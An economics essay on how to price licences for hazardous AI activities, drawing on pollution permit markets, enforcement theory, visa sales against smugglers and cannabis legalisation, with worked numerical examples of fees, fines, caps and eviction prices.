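# Pricing licences for hazardous AI activities: permits, auctions, fees and the ranking of risks

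## What a licence price is and what can set it

A licence allows its holder to do something the law otherwise forbids. Governments license the sale of alcohol, the discharge of waste and the handling of dangerous microbes, and some proposals would do the same for hazardous uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Every such scheme needs a price, even if the price is zero. Economists have studied how to set it for about a century, mostly with smoke, traffic and crime in mind.

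Suppose a regulator licenses two AI activities. One company wants to train a very large model that may turn out to help its users build weapons. The training fills a data centre for months and is easy for an inspector to detect. Another company wants to take a model whose parameters anyone can download, remove its safeguards and use it to find weaknesses in computer networks, which takes a few rented machines. In this example, the training run does more harm on average, and the modified model is much harder to detect. If the regulator sets prices by harm, the licence for the training run should cost more. A regulator worried about evasion might set a high price for the other licence to make up for the operators who get away, or a low one to encourage them to apply. If the regulator auctions both licences, the prices depend on how much money the bidders expect to make, which need not follow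 either harm or difficulty of detection.

### Fees, permits, auctions and fines

A licence fee is a payment that makes an otherwise forbidden activity lawful for the payer. The regulator sets the fee, and operators decide how much of the activity to carry out at that price. Under a system of tradable permits, the regulator instead caps the total amount of the activity and issues permits that add up to the cap. Each permit allows a fixed amount of the activity, and its holder may sell it. The regulator can give permits away or auction them to the highest bidders. If holders can trade freely, the permits end up with a market price in both cases.

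A fine comes afterwards, when the authorities catch someone acting without permission. Living Economics, a teaching site, defines a price as payment for doing what the law permits and a sanction as punishment for doing what it forbids. Most people treat a parking ticket as a price and a fine for drunk driving as a sanction, although both acts are illegal.

In *Crime and Punishment*, a 1968 essay that revived the economic study of law enforcement, Becker (1974) gave this distinction little weight. He wrote that a fine or a prison term can count as "the price of an offense". He cited a newspaper cartoon of a police car with a sign that charged drivers five dollars for every mile over the speed limit and invited them to pick a speed they could afford. Becker is right for an operator who only compares costs, since a guaranteed fee of 50 and a one-in-four chance of a fine of 200 cost the same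 on average. But a licence application also lets the regulator learn who is operating, and where, before anything has gone wrong, and attach conditions.

### Charging for harm

Severity is how bad a harm would be. Expected harm is severity multiplied by the probability that the activity causes the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a firm that stores toxic chemicals in a substandard tank. The tank has a 10% chance of rupturing, and a rupture would do $10 million of damage, so the expected harm of using the tank is $1 million. Severity and expected harm can rank hazards in opposite orders. A disaster costing $10 billion with a probability of one in 100,000 has an expected harm of $100,000, while a $2 million accident with a probability of one in ten has an expected harm of $200,000.

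A regulator can charge the tank's owner $1 million for using the tank, or $10 million if it bursts, and either charge gives the owner the same reason to be careful. But an owner who could pay $1 million may not have $10 million, which favours charging for the act, as a licence fee does. Polinsky and Shavell point out that charging for the act also has a weakness, because someone has to estimate the expected harm in advance, and measuring damage that has already happened is often easier. This weakness is serious for AI hazards with no accident record.

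Charging people for harm to others goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he described cases where one person sells a service to another and incidentally does "disservices" to third parties who cannot get compensation. A factory spoils a residential quarter; motor cars wear out the roads; the drink trade makes extra policemen and prisons necessary. The seller doesn't count this harm as a cost and so sells too much. Pigou proposed a tax as the remedy, and he saw Britain's petrol duty and licence tax on motor cars, whose proceeds went to the roads, as a partial application.

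Economists call a charge equal to the expected harm, *h*, that one more unit of an activity does to others a Pigouvian fee. An operator who would gain *g* from that unit and must pay *h* goes ahead only if *g* is larger than *h*, so every unit that still takes place does more good than harm. The regulator needs to estimate *h* but does not have to know any operator's *g*. In Becker's statement of the rule, society should restrict a harmful activity until the marginal external harm equals the marginal private gain. If the harm exceeds the gain for every unit, the government should ban the activity rather than license it.

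All this assumes that the gains from an activity should count as a social benefit. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, note that some writers refuse to count offenders' gains, and that excluding them argues for more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence. Excluding gains seems right for someone who wants an AI system to break into hospitals. It works poorly for a laboratory that takes risks while doing useful work, and licensing only makes sense for activities like the laboratory's.

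### Charging for harm when most offenders get away

Because the authorities don't catch every offender, a fine must exceed the harm to deter correctly. If they find and penalise an offender with probability *p*, a fine equal to the harm *h* costs the offender only *ph* on average. A fine of *h/p* raises that average to *h*. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $1,000 harm with a 25% chance of detection, for which the fine should be $4,000. They trace the formula to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. It also holds for uncertain harms if *h* is the expected harm.

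The fine is divided by *p*, but the licence fee is not. A licence buyer always pays the fee, so a fee of *h* already covers the harm. A regulator who also divided the fee by *p* would charge most for licences where unlicensed operation is hardest to detect.

### Letting demand set the price

With tradable permits, the regulator caps the number of permits and the market sets the price. Operators buy permits as long as one more is worth more to them than it costs, and competition moves the price to the clearing price, at which they want exactly as many as the cap allows. *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant* (Malik, 1990) sets out the standard model for pollution, in which each firm that obeys the rules pollutes up to the point where the profit from one more unit equals the permit price. Everyone therefore pays the price that the last buyer is willing to pay.

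Harm affects the clearing price only through the cap. The clearing price equals the Pigouvian fee if and only if the regulator sets the cap so that the last permitted unit brings a gain equal to its harm. Two hazards with the same expected harm and the same number of permits can have very different clearing prices because one is more profitable than the other.

### The highest enforceable fee

An operator can avoid paying a fee or permit price *t* by acting without a licence or by staying out. An operator who buys the licence keeps *g − t*, one who acts without it keeps *g − pF* on average, where *F* is the fine, and one who stays out gets nothing. So the operator buys a licence only if *t* is no higher than *g* and no higher than *pF*.

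The gain *g* is the same whether an operator buys a licence or cheats, so it cancels. In this simple model, no operator will pay more for a licence than the expected fine, *pF*, however lucrative the activity, so the highest enforceable fee is *pF*. *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with a Self-Reporting Requirement* (Stranlund and Chavez, 2000) gives the same condition for pollution permits: a firm complies only if the permit price is no higher than the probability of an audit multiplied by the penalty for one more unit of violation.

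There is a second limit, because *F* cannot exceed what the operator owns. A fine of a billion on a firm worth a million is in practice a fine of a million. (Polinsky and Shavell assume, for simplicity, that the gain from the offence is not itself available to pay the fine. A profitable AI business would have its earnings to hand, which raises the limit somewhat.)

Setting *t* equal to *h* in this condition gives back the formula for the fine. A Pigouvian fee holds only if *h* is no higher than *pF*, so *h/p* is the smallest fine that allows a regulator to charge for the full harm.

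Suppose each operation causes an expected harm of 100, the fine for acting without a licence is 200, and the detection probability is 0.25. The Pigouvian fee is 100 but the expected fine is only 50, so operators act without a licence. An operator with a gain of 70 ought to stay out, because its gain is less than the harm. It acts anyway, keeps 20 on average after fines, and leaves society 30 worse off. Operators with gains above 100 also skip the licence. Their gains exceed the harm, but the regulator does not know who they are.

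Cutting the fee to just under 50 brings the operators into the licensing system, which gives the regulator a register of them and the chance to impose safety conditions. It does not reduce the number of operations, because everyone who gains more than 50 from operating was already doing so and continues to.

To make a fee of 100 hold, the regulator needs a fine of 400 with a detection probability of 0.25, a fine of 200 with a probability of 0.5, or some other pair whose product is 100. Raising the fine costs the state almost nothing, whereas raising detection means paying more inspectors. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the fine rises from $4,000 to $10,000 while detection falls from 25% to 10%, so the expected fine stays at $1,000 and the state saves on enforcement. But this works only up to the value of the offender's assets. A firm that owns 200 cannot pay a fine of 400, so the regulator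 has to improve detection instead.

Better detection costs money, and Polinsky and Shavell show that a government that takes this into account will stop a little short of full deterrence. When the expected fine equals the harm, the last operators it deters would gain about as much as the harm they would do. Letting them act causes almost no net loss to society, and monitoring slightly less closely saves money. The highest licence fee worth enforcing is therefore normally somewhat below *h*, even when the firm can pay.

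### Permits under the same limit

In this example, ten permits replace the fee, while the fine stays at 200 and the probability of detection at 0.25. When would-be operators are ranked by how much they value a permit, the tenth would pay 70, the next three would pay 65, 60 and 55, and everyone ranked below them would pay less than 50. With perfect enforcement, the top ten would hold the permits and the price would settle between 65 and 70.

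With an expected fine of 50, the price cannot reach that level. Nobody pays more than 50 for a permit, because going without one costs 50 on average. The price also cannot stay below 50, because thirteen operators would then compete for ten permits. It therefore settles at 50, where ten operators hold permits and three act without them, so the cap of ten is exceeded. Malik reaches the same result for risk-neutral firms that face a constant chance of an audit. The permit price equals the expected fine on one more unit, and evasion leaves the price lower and total pollution higher than full compliance would. He also warns that in a market with few firms, one firm's evasion can move the price for all the others. A market in permits for the most advanced AI models would probably have very few firms.

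To enforce a cap of ten permits at a price of 70, the regulator needs a detection probability of 0.35 with the fine at 200. That is less than the 0.5 it needed for a fee of 100. But if each operation does a harm of 100, a cap of ten is too high, because it admits the tenth operator, who gains only 70. A regulator can therefore enforce the clearing price and still have chosen the wrong cap.

In the United States' trading programme for sulphur dioxide, a pollutant from power stations, the expected penalty for violations did not limit the permit price. Stranlund and Chavez report that permits to emit a ton cost between $100 and $200 in 1998, while the penalty for each excess ton was $2,581. A violator also forfeited a permit for the following year, which brought the effective penalty to between $2,650 and $2,750. At those prices, a detection probability of 0.08 would have been enough to make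 buying permits cheaper than violating. The actual probability was almost certainly much higher, since plants had to fit continuous monitors to their smokestacks and firms had complied perfectly up to that point. Demand under the cap could set the price because detection was easy and the fine was more than ten times the price.

Permit prices change, so a fine that is large enough this year may be too small next year. Stranlund and Chavez suggest tying the fine to the permit price. If the fine is always four times the price, a detection probability of 0.25 is enough to deter violations at any price, as long as firms can pay the fine.

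Real operators will also depart from the simple model. They act on the detection probability they believe in, and a firm that has just paid a fine may revise its belief. Operators who dislike risk will pay something above *pF* for a licence. Mistakes by the authorities lower what operators will pay. If the authorities wrongly clear 10% of the offenders they detect and wrongly fine 10% of the licence holders they investigate, Polinsky and Shavell's formula for errors reduces the expected fine of 50 to an effective 40, because offenders expect to pay less and licence holders may be fined too.

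### The two licences again

The numbers for the regulator's two AI activities are again invented. The training run has an expected harm of 100 and a detection probability of 0.9. The stripped model has an expected harm of 60 and a detection probability of 0.1. Each operator has assets of 200, and the fine is the full 200.

The highest enforceable fee for the training run is 180, so the regulator can charge the full 100. For the stripped model it is 20, so a fee of 60 would go unpaid. The fine that would deter correctly is about 111 for the training run and 600 for the stripped model. Poor detection therefore calls for a larger fine but lowers the highest fee the regulator can enforce. The training run should have the more expensive licence and the stripped model the heavier fine, but a firm with 200 cannot pay a fine of 600. Raising the detection probability to 0.3 would make the fee of 60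 enforceable. Otherwise the regulator can charge 20 and keep a register, or use non-monetary sanctions.

This suggests that expected harm should determine whether a regulator allows an activity and how much of it. Buyers' demand then sets the clearing price for the amount allowed. Detection, the fine and the operators' assets together set the highest enforceable fee, and that limit applies to both Pigouvian fees and clearing prices. These roles are easy to separate partly because the analysis so far has assumed that every unit of an activity does the same harm. In actual permit markets, one price often covers units that do very different amounts of damage.

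## Pollution permits: one price for unequal damage

In 1990 the United States Congress created a market in sulphur dioxide permits to curb acid rain. Each permit, called an allowance, allowed its holder to emit one ton. Emitting a ton near a large city required the same allowance as emitting a ton in a sparsely populated area, although many more people breathed the pollution near the city.

### How the market worked

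The law capped total emissions from power stations. The Environmental Protection Agency gave most allowances to existing plants for free, based on their past fuel use, and auctioned a small share each year. Once a year, each plant had to hand over one allowance for every ton of emissions its smokestack monitors had recorded. It could sell any left over or save them for later. Joskow and Schmalensee report that people expected the allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year once the programme was fully running, so the decision about who got them was bound to be political.

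Using a free allowance still costs a plant the money it could have made by selling it. Suppose allowances trade at $150. A plant that can cut a ton for $90, perhaps by switching to coal with less sulphur, makes the cut and sells the allowance. A plant that would have to spend $400 buys an allowance instead. Trading continues until the last ton each plant cuts costs as much as an allowance, at which point the industry is meeting the cap as cheaply as it can. Muller and Mendelsohn (2007), in *Efficient Pollution Regulations*, cite an estimate that trading saved $150 million a year compared with fixed standards. The estimate covers 660 generating units, which produced 80% of the emissions under the programme.

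Cutting emissions also became much cheaper for reasons unrelated to the market. Carlson, Burtraw, Cropper and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, found that at plants using low-sulphur coal, new technology and falling coal prices had lowered the cost of cutting another ton by more than half since 1985. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute a substantial part of the programme's low cost to the earlier deregulation of the railways, which nobody had intended as environmental policy. With the cap fixed, cheaper coal lowers the allowance price, even though a ton of sulphur dioxide does as much harm as before.

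### Trading damage instead of tons

Economists call the harm from one more ton of a pollutant its marginal damage. For sulphur dioxide, this depends mostly on how many people live downwind. Muller's *Weighing the Value of a Ton of Pollution* (Cato Institute, 2010) put the damage per ton in large eastern cities at 50 times that in rural western locations.

Suppose a ton of pollution does $5,000 of damage near a city and $100 in the countryside. If a city plant buys 1,000 allowances from a rural one, total emissions stay the same and both plants save money, but damage rises by $4.9 million. Because of this problem, Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn (2011), in *The social cost of trading*, doubted that ton-for-ton trading was more efficient than comparable direct regulation. Greenhouse gases don't have this problem because they spread evenly through the atmosphere, so Chan et al. (2012) consider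 permit trading especially well suited to them.

Muller and Mendelsohn proposed keeping the permit market but having the regulator set a trading ratio for each pair of plants, equal to the inverse ratio of their marginal damages. In the example, the rural plant would have to cut 50 tons before the city plant could emit one more. Both amounts do $5,000 of damage, so trades leave total damage unchanged. Each plant then faces a price per ton proportional to the damage that ton does. If the regulator also sets the right cap, the price equals the damage, and the market gives the same result as a separate Pigouvian fee for each plant.

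Earlier economists had suggested other ways to account for location. A regulator could divide the country into zones with separate permits, but a small zone has few traders, and pollution drifts from one zone into the next. It could also issue separate permits for each place where pollution lands. Every plant would then have to buy in dozens of markets and understand the weather well enough to know which ones, whereas under fixed ratios the regulator does that work.

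To calculate the ratios, Muller and Mendelsohn needed the marginal damage of each source. They used a computer model that follows emissions through the air to the people who breathe them, estimates the effects, such as those on health, and puts a dollar value on them. They first ran the model with actual emissions for 2002, then added one ton of one pollutant at one source, ran it again and took the difference in total damage. They repeated this for six pollutants and nearly 10,000 sources, which took about 60,000 runs. The height of the emissions mattered as well as their location. Emissions at ground level did more harm than emissions from tall stacks nearby, especially in cities.

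Muller and Mendelsohn (2009), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, estimated that basing trading ratios on damage would save $310 million to $940 million a year in the sulphur dioxide programme, roughly two to six times the estimated saving from trading itself. They also found that setting total emissions efficiently and covering more sources could save many times more. A regulator with limited time may therefore gain more from setting the right cap than from setting the right ratios. Muller and Mendelsohn later corrected the mortality rates in their work, so the $310 million to $940 million range is only their original estimate.

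Fraas and Lutter (2012), in a comment on *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, argued that damage estimates for individual sources were not ready for use in regulation. Their main example was nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. In many urban counties, the model estimated a negative marginal damage for these gases, because extra nitrogen oxide can destroy some of the ozone in city air. A ratio that holds total damage constant then stops making sense, because a plant whose emissions do harm and a plant whose emissions reduce it can both emit more without changing the total. Muller and Mendelsohn (2012) replied by discussing how to design policy for such sources and how statistical uncertainty affects the ratios.

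### When the regulator misjudges the costs

Weighting permits by damage can lower welfare even when the regulator has good damage estimates. Fowlie and Muller (2013), in *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources*, used data from a large American trading programme for nitrogen oxides that had let plants trade ton for ton. They estimated how welfare would have changed if the programme had weighted each ton by its damage, and found to their surprise that welfare would have been lower. Cutting emissions seems to have cost more than the regulator expected, and weighting the permits would have increased the loss from that mistake.

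In an invented example, a city plant and a rural plant each emit 200 tons before regulation. Each ton does $150 of damage if it comes from the city plant and $50 if it comes from the rural plant. The regulator expects the first ton that either plant cuts to cost $1, the second $2, and so on. The city plant should therefore cut 150 tons and the rural plant 50, which avoids $25,000 of damage at a cost of $12,500. Under ordinary permits with the same total cut of 200 tons, each plant cuts 100, which avoids $20,000 of damage at a cost of $10,000.

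Under the weighted permits, plants therefore spend an extra $2,500 to avoid an extra $5,000 of damage. If every cut costs three times as much as expected, the extra spending rises to $7,500, which is more than the damage it avoids. Under fees, by contrast, plants that face higher costs cut less.

| Policy | Net benefit if costs are as expected | Net benefit if costs triple |
|---|---|---|
| Permits, ton for ton | $10,000 | −$10,000 |
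| Permits weighted by damage | $12,500 | −$12,500 |
| One fee of $100 for both plants | $10,000 | $3,333 |
| Fees of $150 and $50 | $12,500 | $4,167 |

The type of error matters too. If every ton had instead cost a flat $50 more than expected, weighted permits would still have done better than ton-for-ton trading, by $3,000. In the published version of the study, Fowlie and Muller (2019) find that weighting by damage always helps when the regulator knows damages and costs, but that ton-for-ton trading can do better when costs exceed expectations. With a tax, however, charging each source for its own damage remained the better policy even when costs differed from expectations.

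This doesn't seem like a strong objection to damage-based prices as such. The expensive mistake in the example is the cap, and weighting would be much less risky if the regulator could loosen the cap after seeing the costs. But a regulator who cannot revise the cap quickly should be wary of precise ratios.

### Fees or caps under uncertainty

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out when a fee is better than a cap. If the regulator knows all the costs and damages, the choice makes no difference, because for any cap there is a fee that leads to the same emissions. The choice matters when the regulator has to make it before knowing what cutting emissions will cost. A fee then fixes what polluters pay for another ton but leaves total emissions uncertain, while a cap does the reverse.

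Let *c* be the amount by which the cost of cutting another ton rises with each ton already cut, and let *d* be the amount by which marginal damage rises with each ton emitted. If both curves are straight lines and the error in the regulator's cost estimate has variance *σ²*, the expected advantage of the fee is *σ²(c − d)/2c²*. So the fee is better when *c* is larger than *d*, and the cap is better when *d* is larger. Greater uncertainty makes the choice more important but doesn't change which side wins. (The formula assumes that errors about costs are unrelated to errors about damage.)

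Suppose *c* is $2, and cutting emissions costs $20 a ton more than the regulator expected. Plants under a fee cut 10 fewer tons, while plants under a cap cut as much as before. If marginal damage rises by $0.50 with each ton, the best response is to cut 8 fewer tons, so the fee wastes $5 and the cap wastes $80. If marginal damage rises by $8 with each ton, the best response is to cut 2 fewer tons, so the fee wastes $320 and the cap wastes $20.

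A cap therefore suits hazards with steep damage, meaning that the harm from each additional unit rises quickly. A hazard can do enormous damage per unit and still suit a fee if the hundredth unit does about as much harm as the first. A cap suits hazards with a threshold, such as waste in a lake that can absorb a certain amount before its fish die. The same test applies to AI licences. If each additional laboratory working on a dangerous system makes the others hurry and cut corners, the harm from one more licence rises with the number already issued, and a cap looks attractive. If each laboratory adds roughly the same risk, independent of the others, a fee is probably better.

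A cap gives this protection only while the permit price stays below the expected fine. Above that price, it works like a fee equal to the expected fine. This is most likely when permits are scarce, which is when a regulator worried about a threshold most needs the cap to hold.

### When monitoring costs money

The regulator of the sulphur dioxide programme could almost assume that firms would comply. Stranlund, Chávez and Villena (2009), in *The optimal pricing of pollution when enforcement is costly*, asked what a regulator should charge when it must pay both to inspect firms and to penalise those it catches. In their model, each firm reports its emissions, pays a tax on every reported unit and risks a fine on every unit it hides. The limit on licence fees applies here too, so if the tax on a unit exceeds the expected fine for hiding it, the firm reports nothing and pollutes as though the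 expected fine were the tax.

They derive a case for full compliance from this. If the tax is 100 and the expected fine is 50, firms evade. The regulator can lower the tax to 50 without changing anyone's emissions, since firms were already acting on a price of 50. Firms then report honestly, and the state no longer has to gather evidence and fight them in court. If the tax is 50 and the expected fine is 80, firms comply, and the regulator can save money by inspecting less until the expected fine falls to 50. The cheapest policy for any given level of emissions therefore sets the fine as high as the law allows and the tax equal to the expected fine. Everyone complies, but the tax may be well below the harm the emissions cause.

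The argument depends on penalties being costly to collect and taxes being free to collect. If both were free, society would be equally well off whether firms paid taxes or fines. The model also assumes that firms can pay whatever they owe, that the regulator carries out the inspections it announces, and that the fine is proportional to the amount hidden. Real fines are often proportional too, but they vary greatly in size. Stranlund and colleagues report that Poland fined evaders of its sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide taxes ten times the tax, which would deter a firm facing a one-in-ten chance of detection. Sweden charged evaders of its nitrogen oxide tax only the unpaid amount plus interest, which deters evasion only if detection is almost certain.

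The one exception to full compliance arises when worse violations are easier to notice, for instance because they produce more smoke. A regulator can then sometimes inspect less and tolerate some evasion. It will have more offenders to penalise, so it saves money overall only if the inspections were the larger expense. Steeper fines for larger violations do not produce this saving by themselves, nor does auditing based on what firms report.

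Raising the tax by a dollar reduces pollution, but it also makes cheating more tempting, so the regulator has to inspect more. The paper's second result is that the best tax is the one at which these two effects balance.

Suppose a pollutant does $100 of harm per ton and the maximum fine is $400 per ton. Enforcing a tax of $100 per ton requires a 25% chance of detection, so that the expected fine equals the tax, and each extra dollar of tax requires another quarter of a percentage point. At plant A, each extra dollar of tax cuts emissions by 2 tons and adds $20 to inspection costs. The regulator should stop raising the tax at $90, where cutting a ton costs the plant $10 less than the harm it prevents, so the $20 gain from cutting 2 tons only just covers the extra inspection. Plant B responds to the tax in the same way but is harder to inspect. Each extra dollar of tax adds $80 to inspection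 costs, so its tax should stop at $60. Plant C is as easy to inspect as A but finds it harder to cut emissions. Each extra dollar of tax removes only half a ton, so its tax should also stop at $60.

One price for all three plants would be wrong even though they do the same harm per ton. This is a separate objection to a single permit price, and it applies even to a pollutant that does the same damage everywhere. But the regulator can set different prices only if it can see the differences between firms in advance. If it knows only which industry a firm belongs to, it can set one rate per industry, and if it can't tell the firms apart at all, a single rate is the best it can do. The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much the prices should differ. For sulphur dioxide the differences would probably have been small, because closer checks on the plants would have cost little.

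*Imperfect observability of emissions and second-best emission and output taxes* (Cremer and Gahvari, 2002) reaches a similar conclusion about the tax from a different starting point. Firms in its model conceal some but not all of their emissions, because the expected fine rises at an increasing rate as the hidden share grows. A firm's behaviour depends on its effective tax, which is the tax it pays on reported emissions plus the fine it expects on the rest, averaged over every unit it emits. The government chooses the tax and the intensity of inspection together, and pays for the inspection.

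The best effective tax in this model equals marginal damage minus the extra monitoring cost of reducing emissions by one more unit. It is always below marginal damage because monitoring is never free. It also varies by industry, because some industries are harder to monitor and firms differ in the cost of cutting pollution.

The official tax rate can still be higher than the marginal damage. Suppose marginal damage is 100 and the extra monitoring cost is 12, so the effective tax should be 88. If firms hide 40% of their emissions and the expected fine is 22 per unit emitted, the official rate must be 110. Firms then pay an average of 66 in tax and 22 in fines per unit, for a total of 88. Someone who saw only the official rate would think the government was charging more than the damage.

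Cremer and Gahvari also find a use for taxes on the product. If the government can charge only 88 for pollution that does 100 of harm, it can recover the remaining 12 by taxing the goods that the polluting industry sells, which are easier to count. Such a tax gives a firm no reason to produce more cleanly, but it raises the price and reduces how much people buy. Their result assumes that firms can't evade the product tax. A licensing authority could in principle do something similar for a hazardous use it can't observe, by putting part of the charge on sales or equipment it can observe.

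Cremer and Gahvari accept some evasion as part of the best policy, whereas Stranlund and colleagues think that models of this kind may describe badly designed policies, because the models leave out the cost of penalising offenders. The argument for charging a price that firms will actually pay seems stronger to me where a fine means a long court case, as it might against a large AI company.

Sulphur dioxide was unusually well suited to damage-based prices because emissions were easy to measure and economists could model the damage from each source. A regulator with worse data might do better with a few broad price classes than with a separate trading ratio for each operator. It should also expect to charge less than the full cost of the harm where additional inspections are expensive.

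If a regulator charges less for activities that are hard to monitor, firms can lower their tax by making themselves harder to inspect. Stranlund and colleagues mention this danger but leave it for later work. Their model also assumes a fixed list of firms known to the regulator, which is reasonable for power stations. In a market where sellers can operate without appearing on a list, licensed sellers have to compete with unlisted ones on price.

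## Cannabis and visas: licensed prices that compete with an illegal market

A price based on harm can fail if buyers can get the same product illegally. Suppose each ounce of a drug does $200 of harm to other people, and a government lets licensed shops sell it with a $200 tax on top of a production cost of $25. If dealers, who pay no tax, can make a profit selling the same drug for $100 an ounce, most buyers will stay with them. To win those buyers over, the shops have to charge about $100, however much harm the drug does.

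The best argument for setting licence prices by demand and detection comes from research on two illegal markets, people smuggling and cannabis. Emmanuelle Auriol, an economist in Toulouse, has worked out with different co-authors how low the licensed price must be in each market to compete with illegal sellers.

### Selling visas against smugglers

Smugglers charge $2,000 to $10,000 to take someone from Mexico to the United States or from Libya to the European Union, and more than £40,000 from China to Britain. In *Sale of Visas*, Auriol and Mesnard (2016) asked whether rich countries could put smugglers out of business by selling visas.

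In the model, workers compare what they earn at home with what they could earn abroad. Illegal migrants earn less than legal ones, for instance because they can't easily change employers. Skilled workers gain the most from moving, so they will pay the most to do it. Because smuggling is illegal, few competitors enter, so smugglers can charge well above their costs.

In an invented example, 1,000 workers have skills spread evenly from zero to a maximum, and their earnings are proportional to their skill. The most skilled worker can earn $20,000 at home, $100,000 abroad with a visa and $80,000 abroad without one. A single smuggler spends $12,000 on each person he moves. He makes the most profit by charging $36,000, and 400 people go at that price.

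The government now offers visas for $36,000. If the smuggler kept his price, he would lose all his customers, so he cuts it to $19,500. The 175 most skilled workers buy visas, because they would lose the most by working illegally. Another 500 pay the smuggler, who now moves more people than before. His profit falls from $9.6 million to $3.75 million, but he stays in business. Total migration rises from 400 to 675.

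To drive the smuggler out of business, the government has to make his customers prefer a visa even when he charges only his costs. If he charges $12,000, the least skilled worker who would use him gains exactly $12,000 from working abroad illegally. The same worker would gain $16,000 by working there legally. A visa price just under $16,000 therefore means the smuggler can't attract any customers without losing money. In general, the highest visa price that does this is *k × L/I*, where *k* is the smuggler's cost per person, *L* is the gain from migrating legally and *I* is the gain from migrating illegally, both before paying for the journey or the visa.

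At that price 800 people migrate, twice as many as at the start. Auriol and Mesnard show that this is always the number who would migrate if competition had forced smugglers to charge only their costs. The increase is therefore largest where a few smugglers had kept the price high.

Sanctions let the government charge more for visas. If workplace inspections cut the best illegal earnings from $80,000 to $60,000, the visa price that drives out the smuggler rises from $16,000 to $24,000, and migration falls from 800 to 700. If border controls also double the smuggler's costs, the visa price rises to $48,000, which is more than the smuggler ever charged. Only 400 people then migrate, as many as at the start, but all of them legally, and the government collects $19.2 million, which it can spend on the controls.

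Without visas on sale, border controls raise smugglers' fees and can drive out the weaker smugglers, which leaves the others with more market power. Sanctions on employers lower the fees, because they make illegal work worth less to the smugglers' customers. Auriol and Mesnard conclude that a government should divide its enforcement budget so that the last dollar spent on each measure reduces migration equally, and they doubt that governments did. In France in 2008, even a firm large enough to be eligible had only a 1.4% annual chance of being inspected for illegal workers. American immigration agents cut the time they spent on workplace inspections from 480,000 hours in 1999 to 180,000 in 2003, while spending on the border kept growing.

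No country has tried to price smugglers out in this way. Several sell residence to investors, but even Greece, one of the cheapest, required a €250,000 investment in property, far too much to compete with smugglers who charge a few thousand dollars.

### The price that drives out cannabis dealers

Governments have legalised cannabis in many places, so there is more evidence to test the theory against. Auriol, Mesnard and Perrault (2023), in *Weeding out the Dealers?*, define the eviction price as the highest legal price at which dealers can no longer cover their costs. Their model extends the visa model by assuming that legal cannabis is better, because buyers know what is in it, and that people who buy from a dealer risk arrest.

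Let *k* be the dealer's cost per ounce, *p* the probability that the police catch a buyer, *F* the fine, and *b* the value of legal cannabis relative to illegal cannabis. A buyer who gets caught loses the cannabis and the money she spent on it, and also pays the fine. If dealers sell at cost, a risk-neutral buyer will buy from them only if an ounce is worth at least (*k + pF*)/(1 − *p*) to her. Legal cannabis is worth *b* times as much to her, so the eviction price is *b*(*k + pF*)/(1 − *p*).

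This formula doesn't include the harm from cannabis. If legal and illegal cannabis are equally good and *p* is small, the eviction price is close to *k + pF*, the illegal supplier's costs plus the expected fine. Smuggling AI chips costs money, but copying an open-weight model costs almost nothing, so the licensed price would have to depend on penalties and better quality.

For the United States, Auriol and colleagues assume that dealers' costs are $50 an ounce, that buyers face a 0.1% chance of arrest and a $1,000 fine, and that legal cannabis is worth 1.58 times as much as illegal cannabis, based on its strength. The simple formula then gives about $81. Their own figure is $98, because they assume that people fear losses more than they value gains and exaggerate small risks. The expected fine of about $1 then deters buyers as much as a $12 price increase. A small chance of detection may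 therefore support a higher licensed price than the expected fine alone would, as long as buyers keep overestimating that chance.

At $98 an ounce, consumption would rise by 53% to 92%, depending on how strongly buyers respond to price. Auriol and colleagues then varied their assumptions:

| Change from the baseline | Eviction price per ounce | Rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | $98 | 53–92% |
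| No enforcement against dealers, whose costs fall to $15 | $42 | 64–111% |
| Fine for buyers of $5,000 | $169 | 40–68% |
| Legal cannabis worth 3 times as much as illegal | $186 | 37–63% |
| Arrest probability of 1% | $197 | 35–60% |
| Arrest probability of 0.5%, fine of $4,000, legal cannabis worth twice as much | $422 | None |

A government that sets the price to maximise tax revenue will charge too much to drive the dealers out. In the baseline case, the price that brings in the most tax is about $297, three times the eviction price. Depending on the other policies in place, a revenue-maximising price leaves dealers with 15% to 44% of the market. An auction of licences to sell cannabis could have a similar result if the regulator limited their number to make them more valuable, since shops would have to recover what they paid for the licences from customers.

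Prices in American states in 2018 fit this pattern fairly well. Legal cannabis cost $143 an ounce in Colorado and $127 in Oregon, and by 2020 legal sellers had 87% and 86% of those markets. In California, where it cost $344, illegal sales made up about 80% of the market. In Washington the price was $198, and estimates of the illegal share range from 15% to 50%. In 2022 Washington also collected more tax than Colorado, $515 million (roughly $69 per person) compared with $325 million ($58 per person).

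The illegal prices fit the model much less well. According to the model, Colorado's dealers would have had to charge less than about $91 to keep any customers, because their product was worse than what the shops sold for $143. But buyers in Colorado reported paying dealers $242. These figures come from a website where users post what they paid, so they may be unreliable or out of date. Some customers may also have used dealers for reasons the model leaves out, such as being too young to buy legally. The comparison between states supports the link between legal prices and legal market share better than it supports the exact eviction price.

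### Taxing a legal good instead of banning it

If the licensed price depends on keeping up the pressure on illegal sellers, the cost of that pressure matters. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) show in *The Market for Illegal Goods* that this cost depends heavily on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Estimates for illegal drugs vary a lot, but most are below one, and about one-half is typical.

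Suppose dealers sell 1,000 grams of a drug at $10 a gram, and competition keeps the price equal to their costs. More policing raises their costs by 10%, so the price rises to $11. With a demand elasticity of one-half, buyers take 950 grams but spend $10,450 instead of $10,000. All that money covers the dealers' costs, including the costs of hiding from the police and going to prison. Society therefore uses more resources to supply less of the drug. With an elasticity of two, buyers would take only 800 grams and spending would fall to $8,800. The government's costs also rise faster when demand is inelastic, because more dealers remain for it to catch.

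A tax of $1 a gram raises the price by the same amount without making production more expensive. Buyers again buy 950 grams, but those grams cost $9,500 to supply, and the other $950 they spend goes to the government.

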